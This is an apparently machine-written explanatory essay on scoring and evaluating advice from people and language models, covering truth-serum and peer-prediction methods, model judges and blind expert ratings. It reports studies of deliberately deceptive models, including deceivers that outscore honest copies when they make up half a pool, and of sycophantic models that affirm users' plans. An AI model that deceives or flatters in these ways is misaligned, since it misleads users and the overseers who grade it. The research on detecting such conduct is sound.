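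Across 490 questions put to real people, including the art prices and dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and so provided little information for the rule to use.

In 2004 Prelec had used the same idea to score individual advisers, in a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. An answer earns

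ln(share who chose it / share that people on average expected to choose it),

where the average is a geometric one. If 40% of a panel say that the sea could flood the town through the drains, and people on average expected 25% to say so, that answer earns ln(0.40/0.25), about 0.47. If they expected 75% to say no and 60% did, that answer earns ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the vote.

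Honesty raises an adviser's expected score because a person's own opinion is some evidence of what others think. An engineer who believes the drains are dangerous will usually expect more colleagues to share that belief than the rest of the panel expects. The engineer's real opinion is therefore the answer most likely to be surprisingly popular, meaning more common than the panel predicted.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) points out that this guarantee needs a large enough group, and that the organiser can't know how large because the number depends on the participants' beliefs. The advantage of honesty also shrinks when everyone already knows how popular each answer is, or when people give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one engineer may say yes because of the drains and another because of the river.

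Even when it works perfectly, the surprisingly popular rule finds only the best answer that the panel's evidence supports. If the panel knows nothing about a coming ice-sheet collapse, for example, asking its members to predict each other's votes won't reveal it. Prelec and colleagues suggest making this limit explicit by asking what is more likely "given current evidence".

### Do language models know what others miss?

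The surprisingly popular rule works only if a minority know the answer and realise that others don't. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked for such a minority among five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 25 times and predicted how other models would answer. Combining the answers by majority, confidence or surprising popularity was not consistently more accurate than using a single answer. On 100 forecasting questions, every method did about as well as guessing.

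On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The exam's makers had kept questions that leading models of the time got wrong, so the result exaggerates how often the rule would mislead on ordinary questions. But it shows that the rule can pick the wrong answer when models share an error. The models were better at predicting one another's answers than at judging what was true.

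Advisers can agree for reasons other than shared knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with scores as high as 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items. Every version of the Truth Serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, but its calibration error was 21% to 32% lower. Models' predictions of one another's answers may therefore be more useful for deciding how much to trust a verdict than for choosing one.

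*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that when models' errors are not closely related, their most common answer is usually right, because the wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Consensus works better on problems with many possible wrong answers than on yes-or-no questions, where all the models that are wrong give the same answer. No measure of agreement can detect the errors when all the models agree on one wrong answer. The paper calls the share of questions where this happens the shared-error floor.

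### Predicting another group's forecast

Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for questions whose answers will never be known, such as how many deaths a mask mandate would prevent. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two teams and pays each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who thinks the other team is skilled and honest should expect its median to be near the truth, so their best guess at the median is their own best guess at the truth.

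However, forecasters can also give matching answers without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, with a prize if all three give the same figure. They could all say zero, or all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of the three will do the careful modelling regardless, and expects careful modelling to lead everyone to the same figure, only 500 million remains an equilibrium.

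Reciprocal scoring can also penalize advisers for using private knowledge. The engineer who has read the drain plans would score best by ignoring them if the other team is unlikely to have seen them. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each member of the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, a team of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of missing it (0.9⁵⁰). But a team of six, closer to what a council could afford, has about a 53% chance of missing it (0.9⁶).

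To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten questions about the coming weeks, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They told one group that accuracy prizes would depend on the real outcomes, and another that prizes would depend on how close its forecasts were to those of a superforecaster panel. They told a third group that nobody would score its forecasts. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the unscored group's average (lower is better).

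| Group | Error of middle estimates | Error across all five quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The group scored against superforecasters and the group scored on outcomes did not differ significantly on their middle estimates (p = 0.40). Across all the quantiles, the first group did slightly worse than the second (p = 0.03), but still better than the unscored group.

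However, the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so the panel that people were trying to match had a reason to be accurate. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes this as closer to scoring people against a good proxy than to reciprocal scoring. The experiment did not test two teams that each try only to match the other's answers.

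In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many COVID-19 deaths 13 policies would prevent. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The combined median for the United States was 280,000 deaths in 2020, when about 379,000 people died, and 110,000 in 2021, when 317,000 had died by the end of September. The ranking of policies could still be right, but two teams that read the same news and published models can easily agree on a wrong number. In their paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range questions, where an error of this kind might not be discovered for decades.

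### Peer prediction for language models

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other advisers' answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. One adviser is the source, whose answer they want to score, and another is the target. A third party, which can be a small language model, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after reading the source's. The source earns

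ln P(target's answer, given the source's) − ln P(target's answer).

Suppose the third party gives the surveyor's answer a probability of 20%, then raises it to 50% after reading the engineer's answer. The engineer scores ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. If the engineer's answer had been misleading and lowered the probability to 10%, the engineer would have scored about −0.69. The procedure repeats this for every pair of advisers and averages the results.

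Unlike a majority score, this one can reward someone who disagrees with everyone else. An engineer who explains the drains, and why people overlook them, may help the third party predict the other engineers' mistakes. Predicting that engineer's answer from the others' is harder, because engineers who have never thought of the drains give no clue to it.

Qiu and colleagues adapt an equilibrium result from earlier work. If the advisers and third parties share a prior, meaning they agree in advance on how likely every combination of answers is, then honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher payoff. Answering honestly means reporting what one believes, so a panel that sincerely underestimates sea-level rise can be in this equilibrium and still be wrong.

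Real advisers don't share a prior, but Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately the best policy when the pools of advisers and third parties are large and their priors come from the same population. Suppose one answer can change the probability of another by at most a factor of ten, and the priors differ by at most the same factor. The paper's formula then requires about 575 advisers and 575 third parties to guarantee with 95% probability that lying on a yes-or-no question gains no more than 0.5 on average. Smaller pools may work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

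In the training experiment, the researchers first made Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the third party had only 135 million parameters. Training the model on grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

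In tests without training, Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered about 37,000 questions, and the larger models tended to earn higher scores. Peer prediction was also good at telling honest models from ones instructed to deceive, and worked best when the third party was much weaker than the advisers. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak third party can't solve the problem alone, so it relies on the source and a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times larger than the third party, while a language model used as a judge did worse than guessing against deceivers 5 to 20 times its size.

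Telling right answers from wrong ones was harder. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was correct, for advisers with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the third party or judge | Peer prediction | Grades from a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

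Qiu and colleagues note that such correlations are always low when one of the two measures has only two values, right or wrong. That can't explain why some are negative, as with the largest third party, where correct answers tended to score worse than incorrect ones.

The scores, averaged by subject, had a correlation with accuracy of 0.50 overall, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A decision about a sea wall depends on physics but also on local facts, such as the route of a drain, and this evidence gives little reason to trust the score on those facts.

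### When the deceivers are not a minority

Qiu and colleagues tested whether peer prediction only rewards similarity to an honest majority. With six models from different families, three honest and three deceptive, weak third parties could still tell the two groups apart. But in a group of four copies of one model, with a 7-billion-parameter third party, the deceptive copies outscored the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a smaller third party, the honest copies still scored higher at an even split, but results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive.

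Qiu and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out advisers lying together, because it covers only one adviser who lies while the others are honest. Zhang and colleagues show another strategy that the theorem doesn't cover. In their model, each adviser has a considered judgment and can also get a low-effort answer from a language model. If the low-effort answers are related in ways the organiser can't see, advisers can sometimes all earn more by mixing them with their own judgments than by reporting those judgments honestly. This strategy doesn't arise in Qiu and colleagues' theorem because each adviser has only one private answer.

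These incentives also matter only to an adviser that tries to raise its score. A person may try for money or reputation, and a language model may try if its developer trains it on the score. An ordinary chatbot isn't trained this way, so for it peer prediction is only a measurement.

### People and models in one pool

Suppose the council scores its engineers and language models together by how often their answers agree. It asks six engineers and runs one model 14 times. All the engineers say the drains could flood the town, and every run of the model answers that they couldn't. Each run agrees with 13 of the other 19 answers, or 68%, while each engineer agrees with five, or 26%. The model's answer is the consensus because the council collected more answers from the model than from the engineers.

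The surprisingly popular rule can correct this, but only if the engineers know what the model tends to miss. Suppose the model predicts that 5% of the pool will say yes. If the engineers predict 30%, the average prediction is 12.5%. The actual share is 30%, so yes is more popular than predicted and the rule picks it. If the engineers assume that almost everyone will see the danger and predict 95%, the average is 32%. The actual 30% is now below the prediction, so the rule picks the model's answer.

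Zhang and colleagues tested mixed pools with data from paid workers who had labelled online comments as toxic or chosen between chatbot answers. They replaced some workers with simulated cheats, who copied a language model's labels, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. One score they tested compares how often two workers agree on the same question with how often their answers match across different questions, so a worker who always says yes scores zero. This score and Dawid and Skene's model both worked well with few copyists, but got much worse as the share of copyists rose to 20%.

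They propose that the organiser put the same questions to a language model and group the questions by its answers. Workers then earn credit only for agreeing with one another more than the language model's answers would explain. On the chatbot comparisons, a genuine worker outscored a cheat 85% of the time under this rule, compared with 68% under Dawid and Skene's model. In the worst tenth of trials, Dawid and Skene's model ranked cheats above genuine workers more often than not.

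The remedy works best when the organiser uses the same model as the copyists, since a different model won't account for all of their agreement. It also treats human judgment as the standard, so it can't show whether people or models are more accurate. An engineer who independently reaches the model's correct answer gets no credit. That may suit a council that already has the model's advice and wants to know what the engineer adds. The council could also sort the questions by the engineers' answers to see what the model adds.

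Size alone doesn't protect a pool of advisers from shared errors, as the 14 runs show, and diversity, the other usual remedy, is hard to judge from the outside. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models were both wrong on a four-option question, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in 99.9% of such cases, although no public information connects them. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not show that small models from the same family shared more errors than models from different families.

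Denisov-Blanch and colleagues think real independence would require models with separate training data or objectives, or new information from search, tools or people. A council can't retrain models, but it can give each one a single vote and include engineers who have inspected the site. It can also use seed questions to count how often two advisers give the same wrong answer, and treat them as one adviser if they nearly always do. It would need to do the same with engineers who all relied on the same regional flood study.

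## What do expert ratings of human and machine advice show?

In blind comparisons, raters often prefer a language model's advice to a person's, or see little difference between them. These ratings are good evidence of how advice comes across to a reader, but weaker evidence of whether it is right. A council could ask outside engineers to compare its own engineer's report with the model's, but those engineers couldn't check either report against the actual sea level in 2090.

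### How a blind comparison works

Researchers collect questions, get answers from a person and a model, remove anything that reveals who wrote each answer, and ask experts to score or rank the answers. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* describes a careful study of this kind, on end-of-life care. The researchers used sealed envelopes to assign physicians to write alone or with an AI. For each of 15 questions, raters read a physician's answer, an AI's answer and a joint answer, in random order. They knew that the study compared different kinds of answer, but not which kind they were reading.

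An expert rating records an opinion formed on reading the advice. The expert may notice a factual error, a missing step or a harsh tone, but does not see what happens to someone who follows the advice, and does not pay for it. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those that physicians recommended. A rater who values thoroughness could easily prefer the longer list of tests without considering the cost.

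The choice of cases can also favour one side. HealthDay's *AI Recommendations More Often Better Quality for Virtual Care Visits* describes a study of 461 online medical visits in which raters judged 77.1% of an AI system's recommendations optimal, compared with 67.1% of the physicians' decisions. The study excluded visits for which the AI's confidence in its recommendation was too low. The physicians also had access to the AI's recommendations, so their decisions weren't purely human advice.

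The choice of human advisers to compare with the model matters just as much. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* cites a study in which a model's medical answers were preferred to a generalist's but not to specialists'. A comparison with whichever doctor was available would have missed this difference.

### Chatbots against Reddit's favourite advice

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. Each post had four replies: the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and one each from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, human resources, counselling and fitness training. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but concede that they may not technically be. Each rater read two posts, scored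 the replies from 1 to 7 on six statements, and ranked them twice, once for overall effectiveness and once for benefit over the following months.

Experts placed advice from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above both human comments in both rankings, and the gap was wider for long-term benefit. GPT-4o scored slightly better than the newer GPT-5 on almost every statement, although their rankings did not differ significantly.

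The models might have seen the original posts in training, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 20 posts from November 2025. Three of the researchers did the rating, so this test is weaker than the main study, but their average scores roughly indicate how large the differences are.

| Statement | Top-voted comment | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to be effective | 4.73 | 5.98 |
| Clear and thorough | 4.62 | 6.35 |
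| Supportive and respectful | 5.03 | 6.57 |
| Tailored to the person | 5.00 | 5.92 |
| Would seek advice from this source again | 4.67 | 6.33 |
| More focused on pleasing than on objective guidance | 3.45 | 5.03 |

A high score on the last statement is a criticism. The raters thought GPT-4o was more eager to please but expected its advice to work better.

People could have given better advice than the top-voted comments. One post came from a 31-year-old man with no job and few friends, whose main interest was fitness. The top comment suggested in one sentence that he become a fitness instructor, while GPT-4o wrote several paragraphs of encouragement and five numbered suggestions. A counsellor with an hour to spare would have written more than the commenter did. The study therefore shows that models can beat popular advice from strangers, but it did not test them against professionals.

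### What else can sway a rater?

Length probably explains some of the difference in ratings. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists compared an AI answer of about 290 words with a human answer of about 55. Their median score for comprehensiveness was 5 for the AI and 2 for the human. A 55-word answer has little room to be comprehensive, so we can infer little from these scores about what either adviser knew.

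Length and content are hard to separate in Kumar and colleagues' second study. GPT-5 revised the top Reddit comments in two ways, and 49 new raters compared the results with revised versions of GPT-4o's replies. The comments that GPT-5 revised by finding and filling gaps grew from an average of 113 words to 317, and raters ranked them first for overall effectiveness. Those it revised using suggestions from the first study's raters stayed at about 120 words and ranked last. But raters ranked both versions of GPT-4o's replies above the long comments for long-term benefit, so they did not simply reward the highest word count.

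Researchers can set a word limit for both advisers, though this may cut useful content as well as padding. They can also have one writer present all the ideas. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) did this when comparing methods of generating research ideas. Each method chose three concepts to combine, and the same model wrote up every combination from the same instructions, so that no method could benefit from a more fluent writer. A council could have a clerk put both reports into one template, provided each adviser checks that the clerk hasn't changed the meaning.

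Advice can also earn a good rating by agreeing with the reader. An evaluator can test for this by putting a mistake in the question and seeing whether the adviser objects. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave four models flawed instructions from managers and found that some challenged the false assumptions while others went along with them. The council could tell both its advisers that the quay stands half a metre higher than it does, and see which one checks the survey. Outside experts, like the council, may favour advice that agrees with them. If they all rely on the regional flood study, they may mark down a report that correctly disputes it.

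People can rate identical advice differently depending on where they think it came from. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 2,280 people read the same medical advice with different labels. They judged it less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they believed an AI had been involved, even alongside a physician. The effect was small in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, which tested 1,502 American adults. Labelling the source as a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT explained only about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice, after allowing for the other factors tested.

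The evidence on doctors is mixed. Jikguard's *Patients trust AI's medical advice over doctors* (2025) describes a study in which doctors rated AI answers as less accurate only when they knew the source. But *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. Their similar willingness to follow both sources doesn't show that the two were equally accurate.

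Removing the labels does not always hide the source. Kumar and colleagues' raters identified the models' replies as AI-generated far more often than the human comments, although they also suspected about a fifth of the human comments. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, blinded clinicians guessed the source of therapy messages better than chance, but rated the human and AI messages about equally. Researchers should therefore ask raters to guess the source after they finish scoring, and check whether the guesses predict the scores.

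### Whose opinion counts?

Experts and laypeople can want different things from the same advice. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* describes a comparison of ChatGPT with sleep specialists in which both laypeople and professionals found ChatGPT more empathetic. Laypeople also found it more helpful, but professionals found the specialists more helpful. Combining these ratings into one score would have hidden the disagreement that matters most to a patient.

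Laypeople may also fail to notice bad advice. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants could not tell doctors' answers from a model's. They rated the model's accurate answers highest, and its inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors'. Their ratings therefore partly reflected accuracy, but not enough to protect someone who received an inaccurate answer.

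Moral advice can't be checked against an answer key. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* includes a pilot study in which people chose between an AI's advice on ethical dilemmas and a professional ethicist's. Members of the public chose the AI's advice 59.6% of the time, MBA students 51.3% and a panel of experts 55.5%. Only the public's preference was statistically significant. The experts' result is compatible with a true rate of choosing the AI anywhere from about a third to three-quarters, so it doesn't establish that they considered the two equally good. McGrath's argument about moral experts implies that even a clear preference would show only which advice people found more persuasive, not which was morally right.

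### How much do the experts agree?

If two experts rate the same advice, some of their agreement will be luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) provides a small example. The study tested whether unsupported diagnoses in AI-written medical notes carry over into later summaries. A clinician checked 24 cases without seeing the verdicts of the study's automatic evaluator. The results were:

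| | Clinician: carried over | Clinician: not carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: carried over | 10 | 2 |
| Evaluator: not carried over | 0 | 12 |

The evaluator and the clinician agreed on 22 of the 24 cases (91.7%). The evaluator said "carried over" in 12 cases and the clinician in 10. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both say "carried over" in 12/24 × 10/24 = 21% of cases, and both say "not" in 12/24 × 14/24 = 29%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.917 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.83.

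The same 91.7% agreement could be no better than chance. Suppose two engineers each check 24 designs for a rare fault, and each reports it in one design, but they pick different designs. They also agree on 22 of 24, because they both pass almost everything. Chance agreement is 92.0%, so kappa is −0.04. A report that gives only the percentage doesn't distinguish this case from one where agreement is well above chance.

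Reliability figures for a panel can also sound better than they are. The three physiotherapists had a reliability of 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but that figure describes the average of their ratings. The standard formula for converting it to a single rater gives

0.826 / (3 − 2 × 0.826) = 0.61.

A council that consulted just one of them should expect the lower figure.

Disagreement between experts limits what a comparison can show. Suppose the council has many pairs of reports, one from the engineer and one from the model. For each pair, most experts in the field would prefer the same report, but any individual expert does so only 70% of the time, independently of the others. Two experts will then choose the same report on

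0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

of pairs. Even if the prevailing preference is for the model's report every time, the model will win only 70% of the individual votes.

The model would also win 70% of the votes if the experts always agreed with one another and preferred its advice on 70% of the pairs. In that case the engineer gives the better advice on the remaining 30%, and the council would want to know which questions those are. To distinguish the two situations, several experts have to rate each pair. Some of their disagreement will be noise, but some may arise because the question left out facts and the experts made different assumptions about them.

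### Why a model judge can match the panel

Expert time is expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. They may then report that the model agrees with the experts' average more closely than the experts agree with one another. The example above shows why this claim is weak.

Suppose the judge is exactly as erratic as one of the experts, and also follows the prevailing preference 70% of the time. It will agree with any single expert on 58% of pairs. But a majority vote of five experts cancels out some of their individual errors and follows the prevailing preference about 84% of the time. The judge will therefore agree with the majority on

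0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.16,

or about 63% of pairs. With a very large panel, the figure would approach 70%. A sixth human expert would do just as well, so the fair comparison is between the judge and an expert who was left out of the average.

A judge could do better still by always choosing the report most experts prefer. It would then agree with individual experts on 70% of pairs, while they agreed with one another on 58%. But this would only make it a good predictor of the experts' opinions. If the experts preferred longer reports, a judge that only counted words could achieve the same score.

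Agreement also varies with what the judge assesses. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators on matched cases. In another study, the best of five model judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining several judges helped little. *AI Consilium* therefore recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion. For example, a judge that reliably recognises a clear explanation may still miss a dangerous one.

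DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, propose eliminating poor language-model judges before experts spend time on them. They check for missing or constant scores, for judges that favour models from their own family, and for conclusions that change depending on which judge is used. When they tried this on an AI coach for dental hygiene students, they found that one judge flagged invented facts that no other judge did, and that truncated answers had distorted the comparison between two versions of the coach. Their screening can't show which judges are accurate, since judges with the same bias can agree with one another. They propose a final step, not yet carried out, in which dental hygiene experts grade the answers without seeing the judges' scores. The researchers would then keep a judge if it agreed with the experts about as well as the experts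 agreed with one another.

### Trusted advice may change nothing

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured both what people thought of advice and what they did after receiving it. Participants entered a real lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers told those with an adviser whether it was a person or an AI, but only 64% of those who talked to a person believed it.

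On average, people rated ChatGPT 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers. If the ratings followed a bell curve, there would be about a 74% chance that a random person advised by ChatGPT would report more trust than one advised by a human. People also rated ChatGPT as more rational and convincing, by similar margins.

Donations averaged £25.80 after advice from ChatGPT, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice, and did not differ significantly. The advice may still have affected donations. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval for ChatGPT's effect, compared with no advice, from a decrease of about £10 to an increase of about £1.

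One explanation is that the two kinds of adviser recommended almost the same thing. When they named a sum, ChatGPT suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisers £35.90. When the researchers put the decision to ChatGPT directly, however, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. With users it adapted to the person, affirming their plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. An adviser who mostly endorses a person's existing plan can earn trust without changing the decision. Isolated questions may also be a poor test of a model's advice, because the model may answer differently once a councillor, for example, has explained which answer the council would like.

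The human advisers were fellow participants, not professionals, and wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with ChatGPT's 525. So the ratings don't show that people would trust ChatGPT more than a financial adviser or a charity expert.

Other evidence also suggests that good ratings need not lead to good outcomes. Maier and colleagues cite research by Luettgau and colleagues, who found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that the advice does not improve their well-being. *Large language models for promoting physical activity* reviews a study in which health professionals and laypeople rated a model's messages as more effective than messages written by health professionals. Nobody in that study received the messages as a patient, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone exercised more.

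### When people follow the wrong advice

Where the right answer is known, researchers can measure whether advice makes people more accurate. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions first alone and then with a model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 64% of the time.

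Citations made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was correct. When the model cited a source that supported its answer, physicians' adoption of correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but their resistance to incorrect advice fell from 92% to 35%. On these figures, because the 57-point loss is larger than the 43-point gain, supporting citations improve accuracy only if the model is right in more than 57% of the cases where either the model or the physician is right, but not both. The physicians judged whether the sources supported the answers, so some may have seen support because the answer had already convinced them.

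Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, and about 70% did. For half the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in some of the suggestions. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) reports that three of the six suggestions were wrong, and that this group averaged 73.3% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given accurate suggestions. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 23 percentage points. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm.

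Bihorac also describes a 2023 experiment in which 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI system. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the system had relied on did little to help.

These experiments compared AI advice with no advice, or good AI advice with bad. None included a group that received the same wrong advice from a human colleague, so they don't show whether people resist a mistaken expert any better than a mistaken model. A council could measure how much each of its advisers influences councillors. Each councillor would write down a wall height and how confident they are in it before reading either report, and again after reading each one. Half the councillors would read the engineer's report first, and half the model's.

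## What happens when the right advice depends on who is asking?

Advice that suits most people can be wrong for some of them, so the ranking of two advisers can depend on who is asking. Evaluators can allow for this by describing the asker to the advisers and graders, or by letting the advisers ask questions. The choice matters because language models have done much worse when they had to get the facts from a person than when they were given the facts at the start.

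### One question, several right answers

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Is coffee good for you?" A model might reply that coffee contains antioxidants and improves alertness. That answer would satisfy many people but would be unacceptable advice for someone with certain health conditions. An adviser who first asked "Do you have hypertension?" could give each person a suitable answer.

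Advice about coffee can depend on whether the asker has high blood pressure, which the adviser can find out by asking. Two people with the same blood pressure may still need different advice because one would give up coffee for a small gain in health and the other would rather keep the pleasure of drinking it. The adviser can ask about those preferences too, or describe the trade-off and leave the choice to the asker. But if researchers don't know how coffee affects people with some rare condition, no question to the asker will help, and the adviser should say how uncertain the answer is.

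The answer to the council's question, "Is 4 metres high enough?", depends on what stands behind the sea wall, how much tax the residents would pay for extra safety, and what the ice sheets will do. If two advisers recommend different heights, the council needs to know whether they assumed different buildings, weighed safety against tax differently, or disagreed about the ice sheets.

### How a ranking reverses

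Suppose adviser A scores 0.9 when the asker is of the usual kind and 0.3 when the asker is unusual. Adviser B scores 0.7 for both. If a share p of askers are of the usual kind, A's average score is

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p,

which is higher than 0.7 only if p is more than two thirds.

| Share of usual askers | Adviser A | Adviser B | A for usual askers, B for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
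| 67% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 95% | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

Two honest evaluators could therefore rank A and B in opposite orders because they drew their test questions from different populations. If the test doesn't say who is asking, and the graders all picture the usual asker, A will score 0.9 and B 0.7 whatever the real mix of askers is.

The last column shows the gain from finding out who is asking before choosing an adviser, compared with using the better single adviser for everyone. The gain is largest, at 0.13, when A and B are tied, and it almost vanishes when nearly all askers are usual. These averages treat every failure as equally serious. If A's bad advice could put an unusual asker in hospital, B might be the better choice even when 95% of askers are usual.

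### Telling the graders who is asking

Malaviya and colleagues wanted to know how much this affects published rankings of language models. They took 3,580 questions from five sets that researchers use to compare models, and had GPT-4o classify them. About 76% were open-ended, 19% depended on opinion or values, and 18% lacked information essential to any answer (a question could fall into several groups). Three models all classified 1,881 of the questions as needing more context.

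For each of those questions, the models wrote an average of about nine follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. For a request to plan a Swiss holiday, they asked about budget, interests and travelling companions. The researchers then picked one answer to each follow-up question to describe an imaginary asker. People who checked a sample of the follow-up questions considered about 76% of them important.

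Human and model judges compared answers from three pairs of models, with and without these descriptions. The table shows how often each of two models won; the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Who saw the description | Human judges: GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | Model judges: GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| Only the judges | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| The judges and both models | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

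The ranking reversed under both kinds of judge once the models and judges all had the description. The evidence from human judges is weaker than the percentages make it look, because they come from only 33 wins against 40 without context and 48 against 30 with it. In the last row, the models also wrote new answers after reading the description, so GPT-4o may have gained by adapting its answers better. When human judges ranked the original answers, knowing about the asker made almost no difference.

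Context also raised agreement between judges by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points and made them a little less likely to justify a choice by style or length. Among human judges, agreement rose from 66–71% to 74–76%, but the rise was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs of models. Even with context, people didn't agree much, since three judges choosing at random would average between 63% and 75% on this measure, depending on how often they called a tie.

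When a prompt doesn't describe the asker, a model has to assume something about them. GPT-4o's default answers seemed to suit Western, better-off, young or middle-aged people with a basic knowledge of the subject. This pattern is tentative because it comes from a model judge's ratings, which matched people's ratings only weakly to moderately.

### Real profiles in place of invented ones

Later studies have used more realistic askers. For *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), professionals in health and finance wrote profiles of clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness or isolation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered ordinary questions without seeing the profiles. A model judge then scored the safety of each answer twice, once for a generic user and once for a particular client. For highly vulnerable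 clients, the score fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"), while for clients with low vulnerability it stayed the same or rose.

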